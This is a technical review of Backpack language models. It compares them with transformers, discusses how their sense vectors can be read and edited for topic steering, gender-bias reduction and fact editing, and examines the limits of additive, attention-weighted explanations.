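The Backpack trails a transformer of equal size by 3.5 points. Adding a small nonlinear network between the sum and the output matrix recovers only 0.6 of them, so the linear last step accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. The nonlinear network also makes each term's listed contribution to the logit inexact. When Skianis and colleagues removed large terms one at a time, the change in the logit differed from the term's listed contribution by a median of 48%. In the ordinary Backpack, the two agreed up to rounding.

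Depth matters more. A transformer with eight layers, the same number as the Backpack, is 2.3 points worse than the one with 14. At a fixed model size, parameters used for sense vectors leave fewer for layers, and Skianis and colleagues conclude that this loss of depth is the architecture's main drawback.

Even so, their Backpack is 1.2 points behind the eight-layer transformer, whereas Hewitt and colleagues found no such gap at equal depth. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since it would put a slowly converging model at a disadvantage. The WikiText-103 models processed about 1.3 billion tokens during training, compared with 52 billion for the 2023 models. The transformer baselines were also single runs.

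The last row of the table shows the variant that Skianis and colleagues propose. It computes two sets of softmax weights for each sense index and subtracts the second, multiplied by a learned factor, from the first, so some weights can be negative. This closes 31% of the gap to a transformer of equal size at 70 million parameters and 21% at 350 million. The change adds less than 1% to the parameter count but slows training by 12–16%.

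The contributions remain exact, but a sense is no longer guaranteed to push predictions in the same direction in every context, as it was in the original design. With a weight of −0.3, the sense of "nurse" in the earlier example would add −0.6 to the log-odds, favouring "he". Halving the vector would then make "she" more likely in that context and less likely where the weight is positive. An editor would need to know the sign of the weight as well as its size.

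### Larger Backpacks and converted transformers

Hewitt and colleagues could not train models larger than 170 million parameters for their paper, and they said it was uncertain whether larger Backpacks would remain competitive. Later work has only partly answered this question.

Sun and Hewitt repeated the comparison in Chinese, with single characters as tokens. Their smaller Backpack (27 million parameters) did better than a transformer with 18 million, with a perplexity of 16.25 against 16.66. Their larger Backpack (134 million) did worse than a transformer with 104 million, with a perplexity of 9.18 against 8.87. This fits the English results, where the Backpack's advantage also shrank as the models grew.

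In May 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) uploaded a much larger Backpack, with 1.4 billion parameters, according to the file history of Stanford CRFM's *levanter-backpack-1b* (2023). Stanford CRFM's *Model Card for Levanter-Backpack-1.4B* lists 450,000 training steps on OpenWebText. The card includes a loss curve but no benchmark scores and no transformer for comparison, so we know that a Backpack can be trained at this size but not how well it works. There appears to be no published comparison between a Backpack and a transformer above 350 million parameters.

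In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) adapted an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. They trained it on translated sentence pairs so that sentences with the same meaning would have similar mixtures of sense vectors in English and the target language. Across ten tests of reasoning and reading comprehension, the adapted models scored on average 3.6 percentage points higher than a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same target-language data. But the tests were multiple-choice, and every score was within six points of chance. The models also differed in both architecture and training method, so the gain is weak evidence of how Backpacks compare with transformers in general.

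*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) describes the Backpack as a drop-in replacement for the transformer. That holds when training a model from scratch, but most strong models are already trained. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to convert one of them, SmolLM2-360M, by replacing its last hidden state with a mixture of sense vectors and continuing the training in several ways. Its perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357, and its accuracy in completing factual statements fell from 32% to 12% or less. Freezing the original transformer and training only the new parts did not prevent the damage.

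Cruz and Aji blame a bottleneck in the converted model, whose output they describe as an average of K sense vectors. K is usually 32, while it takes 287 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in SmolLM2's hidden states. This explanation doesn't fully apply to the 2023 design, which computes a separate average over positions for each sense index, so a context of 100 tokens supplies up to 3,200 vectors for the sum. Cruz and Aji also say that their argument does not prove conversion impossible, because the sense vectors change with the input.

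Skianis and colleagues tried to rebuild a trained transformer's output using only the terms in which an attention head acts directly on a token's embedding, which is the part that already has the form of a Backpack. The relative error was 0.85, so most of what the transformer computes lies outside that form.

Cruz and Aji's alternative is to leave the hidden state B in place and add the sense mixture M to it, multiplied by a learned number g:

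logits = W(B + gM),

where W is the original output matrix. Training starts with g = 0, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original, and afterwards its perplexity was still 25.1. An analyst can split gM into exact contributions from individual sense vectors, as in a Backpack. The contribution of B, which is the whole of the original model's prediction, stays as hard to interpret as before.

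## What can be read and changed through sense vectors?

Sense vectors are more useful to an analyst when people can interpret them and when changing one has the intended effect on the text. Most of the evidence concerns the 170-million-parameter model that Hewitt and colleagues released, and Hewitt took part in most of that research.

### Reading a sense vector

To read a sense vector, Hewitt and colleagues project it onto the vocabulary, which means multiplying it by the output matrix to get one score for each token. They then label the vector by looking at the tokens with the highest scores.

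| Sense | Label | Token | Some of the highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | relatedness | quickly | quick, quickest, quicker, fast |
| 12 | relatedness | tasty | culinary, tasted, delicious, taste |
| 3 | next piece of text | pizza | cutter, tracker, makers, maker |
| 3 | next piece of text | interest | rate, rates, groups, waivers |
| 14 | objects of verbs, nouns that modify nouns | build | bridges, wall, rapport |
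| 14 | objects of verbs, nouns that modify nouns | appreciate | nuance, beauty, irony, simplicity |
| 7 | associations of proper nouns | Apple | macOS, iCloud, Siri, iOS |
| 7 | associations of proper nouns | Messi | Argentina, Barcelona |

Sense 3 resembles a table of word-pair counts and sense 12 is closer to a thesaurus, though nobody trained the senses to take on these roles. But the same sense can play different roles for different words. Sense 10 mostly concerns gendered pronouns for "nurse", while its top tokens for "science" are "settled", "settle" and fragments of the same word.

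A short list of top tokens also leaves out most of a sense vector's scores, since every token in the vocabulary has one. Chen and Kim looked at the lowest scores as well in *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a student project that Hewitt mentored. Sense 5 of "the" gives very low scores to plural verb forms such as "were", "admit" and "remain", and sense 9 of "and" does the same to past-tense verbs. For content words such as "sports", the scores of a sense follow a bell curve. For function words, they often have a long tail or several peaks, where words of one grammatical class tend to gather.

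To find which senses determine a verb's form, Chen and Kim then calculated each sense's share of the log-odds between two forms, as in "the authors laugh and smile" against "the authors laugh and smiles". Sense 5 of "the" had the largest share, although "authors" is the word that makes the plural correct. "The" has the same sense vectors in singular and plural sentences, so any difference in its contribution has to come from the weights.

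To test this, they computed the weights on one sentence and used them with the sense vectors of its singular or plural counterpart. With weights from the plural sentence, the model switched to the plural verb after a singular subject in all 20 pairs of this type, and the opposite swap changed the verb in 13 of 20. In simpler sentences such as "the author laughs", the first swap worked in only 7 of 20 cases and the second in only 1, so the subject's own senses still matter there. Multiplying sense 5 of "the" by a larger number made singular verbs more likely, and a smaller or negative number made plural verbs more likely, as its scores predict.

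### Do the vectors capture word meaning?

Linguists have collected pairs of words that people rated for how similar or related they are. Hewitt and colleagues compared these ratings with the cosine of the two words' sense vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. They used the cosines for single senses and also the lowest cosine over all 16 senses, reasoning that very similar words should agree in every sense. The table gives the rank correlations between these cosines and the human ratings.

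| Word vectors | SimLex999 | SimVerb3500 | RG65 | WS353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Transformer, 124M | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, lowest cosine | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Best specialised method, one vector per word | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
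| Best specialised method, several vectors per word | 0.605 | 0.528 | – | 0.807 |

Sense 12 does better than GPT-J's embeddings on three of the four tests and slightly worse on RG65, although GPT-J has 35 times as many parameters. The tests compare only word vectors and ignore GPT-J's later layers, where it builds most of its representation of a word. The Backpack also has 16 vectors per word that could do well on the tests, compared with GPT-J's one.

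No single sense is best on every test. Sense 14 has the highest score of any Backpack measure on verbs, but it scores lower than the small transformer's embeddings on RG65 and WS353. Of the specialised methods, which were built for this kind of test, the one with a single vector per word beats every Backpack measure on every test except SimVerb3500. The one with several vectors per word has the highest score on all three tests for which it has a result.

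Skianis and colleagues independently tested the released model and reproduced this pattern. In their variant with signed weights, using the senses to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings works up to 33% better. The weights can also count against a meaning, as when the river sense of "bank" receives a weight of −0.50 in a sentence about finance. But the senses showed no advantage in a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

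Cruz and Aji used the senses they had added to SmolLM2 to choose the right dictionary meaning for 7,253 words in context. Their program compared how strongly each sense was active for the word in its sentence and for the word with its definition. This method scored 64.95, while choosing by the probability that the original SmolLM2 assigned to each definition scored 56.24. Always choosing the first meaning in the dictionary scores 65.2, and systems trained on labelled meanings reach 79.0. The added senses therefore contain information about meaning that is hard to get from the original model's predictions, but the method did no better than a rule that ignores the sentence.

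### Steering text towards a topic

In their first intervention, Hewitt and colleagues make a Backpack write about a chosen topic. The user supplies a few words, such as "arts" and "culture". The program ranks all sense vectors by how strongly they favour those words and multiplies the weights of the highest-ranking ones. At the strongest setting, the top fifth get a factor of 3.3, the next fifth get a factor of 3, and the rest are unchanged. A sense's factor falls back towards 1 once words it favours have appeared in the text.

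The baseline was Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a much slower method that uses gradients to push a transformer's internal vectors towards the topic as it generates text. The researchers generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics and used a separate classifier to check whether each text was on topic. They measured quality with MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text and has a maximum score of 1.

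| Model | On topic (%) | Frequency of the topic words (%) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unchanged | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Transformer, moderate PPLM | 23.9 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| Transformer, strong PPLM | 37.7 | 12.3 | 0.41 |
| Backpack, unchanged | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| Backpack, moderate control | 24.3 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest control | 35.3 | 3.5 | 0.83 |

At similar success rates, the Backpack's text is closer to human text than PPLM's and repeats the topic words less. PPLM can reach a higher success rate, 40.8%, but its MAUVE score then drops to 0.25. Even with the strongest control, nearly two thirds of the Backpack's texts missed the topic.

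Chen and Kim noticed that multiplying some weights without reducing others makes the logits larger overall, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. With very large factors, the model would always choose a single token. To correct this, they divided the sum by the root mean square of all the factors, which reduces the influence of senses unrelated to the topic. The success rate rose from 35.3% to 42.8%, and the frequency of the topic words from 3.5% to 4.8%. They could not compute MAUVE scores, so the text may have been of lower quality as a result. They also describe using 21 topics, whereas the original experiment used 17.

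### Reducing gender bias in pronouns

While inspecting the sense vectors, Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns favours the pronouns of one gender. For "nurse" it raises "She" and lowers "he", "his" and "himself". For "developer" it lowers "she", "her" and "herself". They therefore tried multiplying this vector by a number below 1, or removing it.

Their test put 40 professions into about a dozen templates, producing texts such as "My CEO said that", where nothing else indicates the person's gender. For each text, they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller. They then averaged these ratios, so a model without bias would score 1. For the transformer, they used the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as a gender direction and removed that direction from the profession's embedding.

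| Model and edit | Average ratio | Reduction reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unchanged | 7.02 | – |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, amount tuned for each profession | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unchanged | 4.34 | – |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, amount tuned for each profession | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages measure how far the ratio moves towards 1. The unchanged Backpack's ratio is 3.34 above 1, and removing sense 10 lowers it by 1.46, or 44% of that distance. The ratio itself falls by 34%, or by 50% with tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tuned the amounts on a separate set of templates.

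The effect is large given that only one vector per profession was changed, but the comparison favours the Backpack in two ways. First, the Backpack was already less biased, for reasons the researchers cannot explain, and even without the change its ratio is lower than the edited transformer's. Second, the baseline method comes from work on simple word vectors. When it removes a direction from a transformer's input embedding, the transformer's layers can still recover the association from the rest of the embedding.

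The projections also show that sense 10 captures more than gender. It strongly raises "professional" for "nurse" and lowers "corruption" and "HR" for "developer", so removing it changes those predictions too. Removing it also slightly raised the probability of "they" relative to "he" and "she". The remaining ratio of 2.88 must come from other senses of the profession or from other words in the template. Skianis and colleagues report that suppressing a sense reduces gender bias in their models by up to 39.7%, with negligible drawbacks, and that it works best in the larger models.

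### Moving the MacBook from Apple to HP

Hewitt and colleagues also edited a fact. They wanted the model to associate "MacBook" with HP instead of Apple. Let c be a sense vector of "MacBook", and let a and h be the output vectors of "Apple" and "HP". The edited vector is

c′ = c − (c · a) a/‖a‖² + (c · a) h/‖h‖².

The first subtraction removes the part of c that points in the direction of "Apple", so that c no longer affects the logit of "Apple". The last term adds a multiple of h that is just large enough to raise the score of "HP" by c · a, the score that "Apple" used to have. Both statements are exact only if a and h are at right angles, and the output vectors of two computer makers probably aren't. A sense that had nothing to do with "Apple" stays the same, because c · a is then zero. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple", but the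 version here carries out the projection that the text describes.)

After the edit, the model continued a sentence about the MacBook by claiming that HP "introduced the Hyper 212 in 2014". A similar edit made the model associate the American football player Tom Brady with the Colts instead of the Patriots. The paper gives only a few such samples, without a success rate or a check on what else the model now gets wrong about MacBooks. The edit also works in only one direction. It doesn't change the sense vectors of "Apple", so a text that mentions Apple first can still lead to "MacBook".

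### Editing parts of words in Chinese

Each sense vector belongs to a token, so editing one causes difficulties when tokens are not words. In Sun and Hewitt's Chinese Backpack, each token is a single character, but most words have two or more. Some senses still have recognisable roles. Sense 10 of the character for "sky" favours characters that complete a word, such as the one that follows it in "Tianjin". Sense 12 favours characters with related meanings, such as "early" and "night".

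Sun and Hewitt suspected that the model forms the meaning of a word by mixing its characters' senses in fixed proportions. They measured each character's share of the weight for 120 compounds, 102 loanwords and 104 idioms in several contexts. The share varied by more than 20% in only 4% of cases for compounds, 10% for loanwords and 1% for idioms. Averages of the characters' sense vectors predicted human ratings of how related words are better than a transformer's embeddings did, but worse than word2vec vectors trained on whole words. The correlations on two tests were 0.38 and 0.43 for the averages, 0.23 and 0.33 for the transformer, and 0.56 and 0.63 for word2vec.

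The bias experiment removed one sense from one character in a profession's name. The table gives the same ratio as in the English test for the four reported words.

| Word | Transformer | Transformer, gender direction removed | Backpack | Backpack, sense 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soldier | 70.3 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 21.3 |
| police | 20.9 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 9.5 |
| actor | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
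| teacher | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The edit helps most where the bias is greatest, but finding the right sense was less straightforward than in English. Sun and Hewitt name sense 3 as the largest source of bias, yet their main results are for sense 15, and reducing sense 3 helped with "police" but not with other words. Removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. Since contributions are exact, sense 15 of the other character was presumably counteracting the bias. Sun and Hewitt suspect that the model spreads information about gender over several senses.

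Working with characters also allows finer control. The Chinese word for "beach" consists of a character for "sand" and one for "shore". Multiplying the senses of "sand" by four, while keeping the word's total contribution the same, made the character for "castle" 1.42 times as likely and the one for "sea" 0.62 times as likely. Emphasising "shore" instead made "castle" 0.70 times as likely and "sea" 1.24 times as likely. Loanwords can't be adjusted this way, because their characters only represent sounds.

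### Correcting a model from one example

In these experiments, researchers chose the senses by hand. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, by Hewitt and others at Stanford, automates the choice and sets a stricter test. The editing method gets one simple example of each behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The edited model then has to show the behaviour in more complex text, such as a paragraph that describes the country at length before it mentions the capital. Its average loss on ordinary text may exceed the original model's by only 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, depending on the limit chosen. Under the strictest limit, a model with a loss of 3 would have to stay below 3.00003.

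Each of the six tasks has its own standard of success. The model must give the correct capital a probability of at least 20%, and the name of a company's chief executive at least 5%. It must give a stereotype, such as the claim that researchers are coldhearted, less than 0.1%. The probabilities of "he" and "she" after a profession must be within a factor of 1.5 of each other. For rare verbs, the correct form must be 16 times as likely as the wrong one. The last task tests knowledge of people and things that became well known after 2019, when collection of the training text ended.

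The method, sense finetuning, first chooses about ten of the model's 804,112 sense vectors for each example. It looks for senses with a large weight in the example and a small weight in ordinary text, so that changes to them will rarely affect anything else. It then trains only those vectors and leaves the rest of the model as it was. If the example has y as its correct next token, each training step moves a chosen vector c in the direction

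α (e_y − Σ_y′ p(y′) e_y′),

where α is the weight of c in the example. The vector moves towards the output vector of the correct token and away from the average of what the model currently predicts. For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the method chose senses of "aur", one of the pieces into which the model splits "Nauru", and raised their scores for the pieces of "Yaren". Any other word that contains the token "aur" now has these senses too, and only the weights can keep "Yaren" out of texts about something else.

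The researchers compared this with full finetuning, which trains all parameters, and with LoRA, which makes low-rank changes to a few matrices. They penalised all three methods for changing predictions on ordinary text. The next table shows the original Backpack's success rates and the gains in percentage points under the strictest limit.

| Task | Before (%) | Full finetuning | LoRA | Sense finetuning |
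|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Chief executives | 3.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Pronouns | 9.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| Rare verbs | 56.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| New people and things | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 29.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Sense finetuning's average gain of 4.8 points, against 0.3 for the next best method, comes mainly from pronouns and rare verbs. Its average gain on the other four tasks is 1.6 points. Pronouns and verb forms are choices between two tokens that a single vector can favour or oppose, and the earlier work had already shown that profession nouns have a suitable sense. Knowledge of facts improved much less. After sense finetuning, the model still gave too little probability to the correct capital in about seven of eight cases.

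The gap narrowed under the loosest limit, with average gains of 8.6 points for sense finetuning, 5.7 for full finetuning and 3.4 for LoRA. The sense edits also affected texts where the lesson doesn't apply, such as a paragraph about Japan that should continue with Kyoto rather than the capital. Sense finetuning raised the loss on these texts by 2.2 on average, from 24.8, compared with 0.3 for LoRA and a slight fall for full finetuning. The increase from sense finetuning disappeared under the strictest limit.

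### Passing the corrections to a larger model

The same researchers used the edited Backpack to correct GPT-J, which has no sense vectors. They add the change in the Backpack's predictions to GPT-J's own:

log p_new(y) = log p_GPT-J(y) + β [log p_edited(y) − log p_original(y)] + constant,

where β is a number close to 1 and the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. This requires the two models to share a vocabulary, as GPT-J and the Backpack do.

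The additive form makes the correction easy to follow. Sense finetuning doesn't change the weights, so the bracket equals

Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ (e_y · ΔC(xⱼ)ₗ),

apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate. ΔC is the change to a sense vector and is zero for all but the chosen ones. In a text without any token whose senses changed, GPT-J's predictions therefore stay exactly as they were. It also costs little to run both Backpacks, since a program can compute the weights once and use them in both sums.

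| Average gain in percentage points | Loss up to 0.1% higher | Up to 0.01% | Up to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, full finetuning | 11.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, LoRA | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J with the Backpack's corrections | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

Under the strictest limit, corrections from the Backpack, a model 35 times smaller than GPT-J, worked better than finetuning GPT-J itself. Under the two looser limits, LoRA worked better. Results under the strictest limit depend heavily on finding a good learning rate, and the researchers tried 10 settings for each method on GPT-J but 25 for each method on the Backpack. A longer search on GPT-J might therefore narrow the gap.

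### How ordinary models compare

In the same paper, the researchers also tested an editing method that doesn't use sense vectors. The method, MEMIT, edits facts in transformers by changing the feed-forward steps of selected layers. They applied it to Pythia, a family of ordinary transformers, and allowed loss to rise by 0.01%. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), MEMIT raised the success rate for capitals by 2.7 points when given only the example sentence, and by 21.0 points when the researchers also marked which words named the subject. For pronouns, the gains were 7.3 and 32.2 points.

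The Backpack gained 4.3 and 11.7 points on these two tasks under the same limit. The models differ too much in size for a fair comparison, and MEMIT had extra information in its better runs. Still, the results contradict any general claim that ordinary transformers are hard to edit precisely. However, MEMIT failed on rare verbs (−0.2 points with the subject marked), while sense finetuning improved the Backpack by 15.1 points.

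Cruz and Aji tested steering with the senses they had added to SmolLM2, which is much closer to an ordinary model than a Backpack is. They took 5,161 sentences in which people had suggested substitutes for a word, such as "story" or "piece" for "article". They asked the model for a substitute and made one sense of the word 1.2 times as strong. When the program used the model's own top predictions to help choose the sense, the substitutes became more likely in 89.8% of cases. With a random sense, this happened in 50.6% of cases, so the choice of sense matters. But the total probability of the substitutes rose by only about 0.1% of its previous value.

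Research on steering ordinary models has meanwhile moved to larger models and harder baselines. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for introducing a concept into the output of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting worked best, finetuning came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) later presented a method that substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. When used to suppress a concept, their method also withstood prompts designed to get around the suppression, while suppression by prompting did not.

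The Backpack experiments on topics and pronouns did not include a comparison with prompting. Such a comparison is hard to run at this size because a model with 170 million parameters and no training in following instructions would probably do badly with prompts. The results on suppression suggest that deleting sense vectors could be useful in a larger model, since a user's prompt can override an instruction but cannot restore a deleted vector. Other words in the prompt can still contribute the same association, however.

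## What does the additive form leave unexplained?

A Backpack adds up its sense vectors only in the last step of a long calculation. In the models that Hewitt and colleagues trained, most of the parameters belong to the transformer that computes the weights. The sum accounts for every logit exactly, but someone who wants to know why the model made a prediction may care more about the steps before the sum.

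### Where the weights come from

In Chen and Kim's example, "the" contributed most to the plural verb because "authors" had influenced its weight. The list of contributions shows how much each term added, but not why the weights had those values.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, studied this problem in a more general setting. They start from linear regression, where the output is a sum of terms θᵢxᵢ, and let a neural network compute the coefficients from the input:

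f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) xᵢ.

Without further constraints, they write, this model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and "surely no more interpretable". This is because, for any function F, however complicated, we can set θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and all other coefficients to zero. As long as x₁ is not zero, the sum then equals F(x), and all of it is attributed to the first feature.

Even a simple coefficient can mislead readers. If f(x) = θ(x)x and θ(x) = x, then f(x) = x². At x = 3, the coefficient is 3 and the contribution is 9, which exactly equals the output. A reader who treats 3 as an ordinary coefficient will expect the output to rise by 0.3 when x increases by 0.1, but it rises by 0.61.

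Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's remedy is to make the coefficients change slowly. They also replace raw inputs such as pixels with a small number of concepts hᵢ(x), so the output is the sum of θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x). By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

∇f = Σᵢ θᵢ ∇hᵢ + Σᵢ hᵢ ∇θᵢ.

A reader of the coefficients would predict the first part. The second comes from changes in the coefficients, and training penalises its size. In the example with x², the true slope at 3 is 6 and the coefficient is 3, so the penalty is 3. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one. On the COMPAS data, the penalty also made explanations more consistent for two people who differed only in the race variable.

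Stable coefficients do not guarantee a stable explanation. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) made small changes to an image of a 9 that gave it almost the same concept values as a 2, though the model still classified it as a 9 and the coefficients hardly changed. They also attacked a model that explains a digit by its distance to learned examples. Its coefficients are constant, but after the attack an image that the model classified as a 2 was closest to an example of a 0.

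A Backpack has the opposite weakness. Each of its sense vectors depends on one token alone, so nobody can manipulate them through the context. But the weights on those vectors have no stability constraint, because Hewitt and colleagues trained only on next-token loss, and changing one word can change every weight.

Still, the weights have much less freedom than θ(x). They can't be negative, they sum to 1 for each sense, and the same weight applies to all 50,257 logits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's classifiers can have a separate coefficient for each concept and each possible answer, but in a Backpack, raising the weight on sense 10 of "nurse" to favour "she" also favours "professional", in a fixed proportion. How the transformer chooses the weights can remain opaque, but it can't change what each sense does to the logits at a given weight, so the trick with F(x)/x₁ doesn't work in a Backpack.

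### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether weights of this kind explain anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined classifiers and question-answering systems that read a text with a recurrent network and then take a weighted average of its hidden states. The attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. Jain and Wallace could also shuffle the weights, or search for very different ones, and get practically the same prediction. They reasoned that if two different sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can meaningfully explain it.

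Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but not the argument from alternative weights. A film review in their data has 179 words on average, and the classifier reduces them to a single score. Many different weightings therefore produce the same score, especially when the search for alternatives starts over for each review. The model's own weights are not arbitrary, because it learned them together with its other parameters. They argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only possible one.

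They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by giving every word equal weight. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for telling world news from business news, so attention could hardly explain those predictions. The score fell more for diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, which is harder than changing the weights for one text at a time. On film reviews, one such model used clearly different weights and had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. They concluded that researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction.

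The last test used a model that resembles a Backpack with one sense vector per word. A small network processes each word separately from its neighbours, and the model combines the results using weights from outside that network. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
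| Learned by the small model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the word-by-word model, which had no other access to context, while the alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. This suggests that the original weights contain information about which words matter. With the original weights, the model came within about 0.02 of the full recurrent model on every task, which is encouraging for models that add up fixed terms with context-dependent weights.

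The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training similar imitators failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments.

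In a Backpack, a context of n tokens has 16n weights. The weights for each of the 16 senses must sum to 1, so the transformer can choose 16(n − 1) of them freely. The largest model's output vector has 768 entries. From 50 tokens on, there are more free weights (784 at 50 tokens) than entries to match, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same logits. These include sets with no negative weights, because softmax weights are always positive and a small enough move from the model's own weights towards another solution keeps them positive.

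Jain and Wallace's observation therefore holds for any Backpack of this size with a reasonably long context. In the recurrent classifiers, a large weight on "brilliant" applied to a hidden state that also contained information about the surrounding words, so the weight didn't measure the contribution of "brilliant" even in the original model. In a Backpack, the weight applies to a fixed vector for "brilliant", and the product is exactly what the model added. The alternative weights would describe another model that reaches the same result. They don't make the original weights wrong, but they do mean that we can't tell from the prediction alone which weights the model used.

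### What a weighted average can't express

Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers, but they offer one reason for optimism. If at least 768 of the sense vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then they form a basis for the space of outputs. A sufficiently complex network could then combine them into any output vector.

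A common objection is that adding vectors should not be enough to handle negation. One reply is that a network can detect the negation and adjust the weights, as long as the words in the context supply the necessary vectors. Suppose that, before weighting, one sense of "good" adds 2.0 to the log-odds of "stayed" against "left" in "The film was good, so we", and the corresponding sense of "not" adds −1.5. Without negation, "good" might have a weight of 0.9 and contribute 1.8. In "The film was not good, so we", "not" could have a weight of 0.9 and "good" a weight of 0.1. The total is then −1.35 + 0.2 = −1.15, which makes "left" more likely even though no weight is negative.

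However, a Backpack is more constrained than the basis argument assumes. Its weights must be positive and have a fixed total, whereas the argument allows weights of any size and sign. Each prediction can also use only the sense vectors of the tokens in the context, not those of the whole vocabulary. Two limits follow, both deduced from the published equations. Experiments would have to show how much they matter.

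The simplest case is a context that consists of one token t, repeated any number of times. Every copy has the same sense vectors, so the output is

o = Σₗ (Σⱼ αₗⱼ) C(t)ₗ = Σₗ C(t)ₗ,

because the weights in brackets sum to 1. The model makes the same prediction after one copy as after a hundred. Leemann and colleagues needed to assume a transformer without position information for their similar proof, but in a Backpack, position information doesn't help, because it affects only how the weights are divided among identical vectors.

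In a language where every text is "knock knock knock who", a Backpack has to give the same next-word probabilities after one, two or three copies of "knock". The best it can do is 2/3 for "knock" and 1/3 for "who", which gives a perplexity of 1.89 over these three predictions. A transformer with position information could get very close to 1. The transformer inside the Backpack could count the copies just as well, but the count can't affect the Backpack's predictions. A single different token at the start, such as a marker between documents, removes the strict limit, since the network can then shift weight between the marker and the copies.

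The second limit applies to all contexts. For each sense, the model takes a weighted average of the vectors that the context tokens have for that sense. An average of this kind always lies in the convex hull of the vectors, which is the line segment between them if there are two, the triangle if there are three, and so on. The output is the sum of 16 such averages. If dₗⱼ is the amount that sense l of token j would add to the log-odds of y against z at full weight, then

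Σₗ minⱼ dₗⱼ ≤ log-odds of y against z ≤ Σₗ maxⱼ dₗⱼ.

Evidence therefore doesn't accumulate within a sense. Suppose "loan" and "deposit" each favour "bank" over "river" by 2.0 through the same sense. In Rosenfeld's trigger model, contributions of 2.0 from each word would add up to 4.0. In a Backpack, this sense can contribute at most 2.0 whether the text contains one of the words or both, and any further support has to come through other senses. A Backpack with a single sense vector per token would have the same limit as SLALOM, whose score can't go beyond that of the most extreme token in the text. Sixteen senses loosen this limit because each can draw on a different token.

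Short contexts are especially restrictive. With ten tokens, there are only 16 × 9 = 144 free weights, so changing them can vary the output in at most 144 of 768 directions. In "17 + 25 =", with each number and sign as one token, the output can vary in at most 48. The answer depends on both numbers together, but each sense vector depends on only one token, and the model must use the same vectors for "17" in every sum that contains it. Gao and colleagues write more generally that adding fixed sense vectors may limit expressivity if the senses interact non-linearly.

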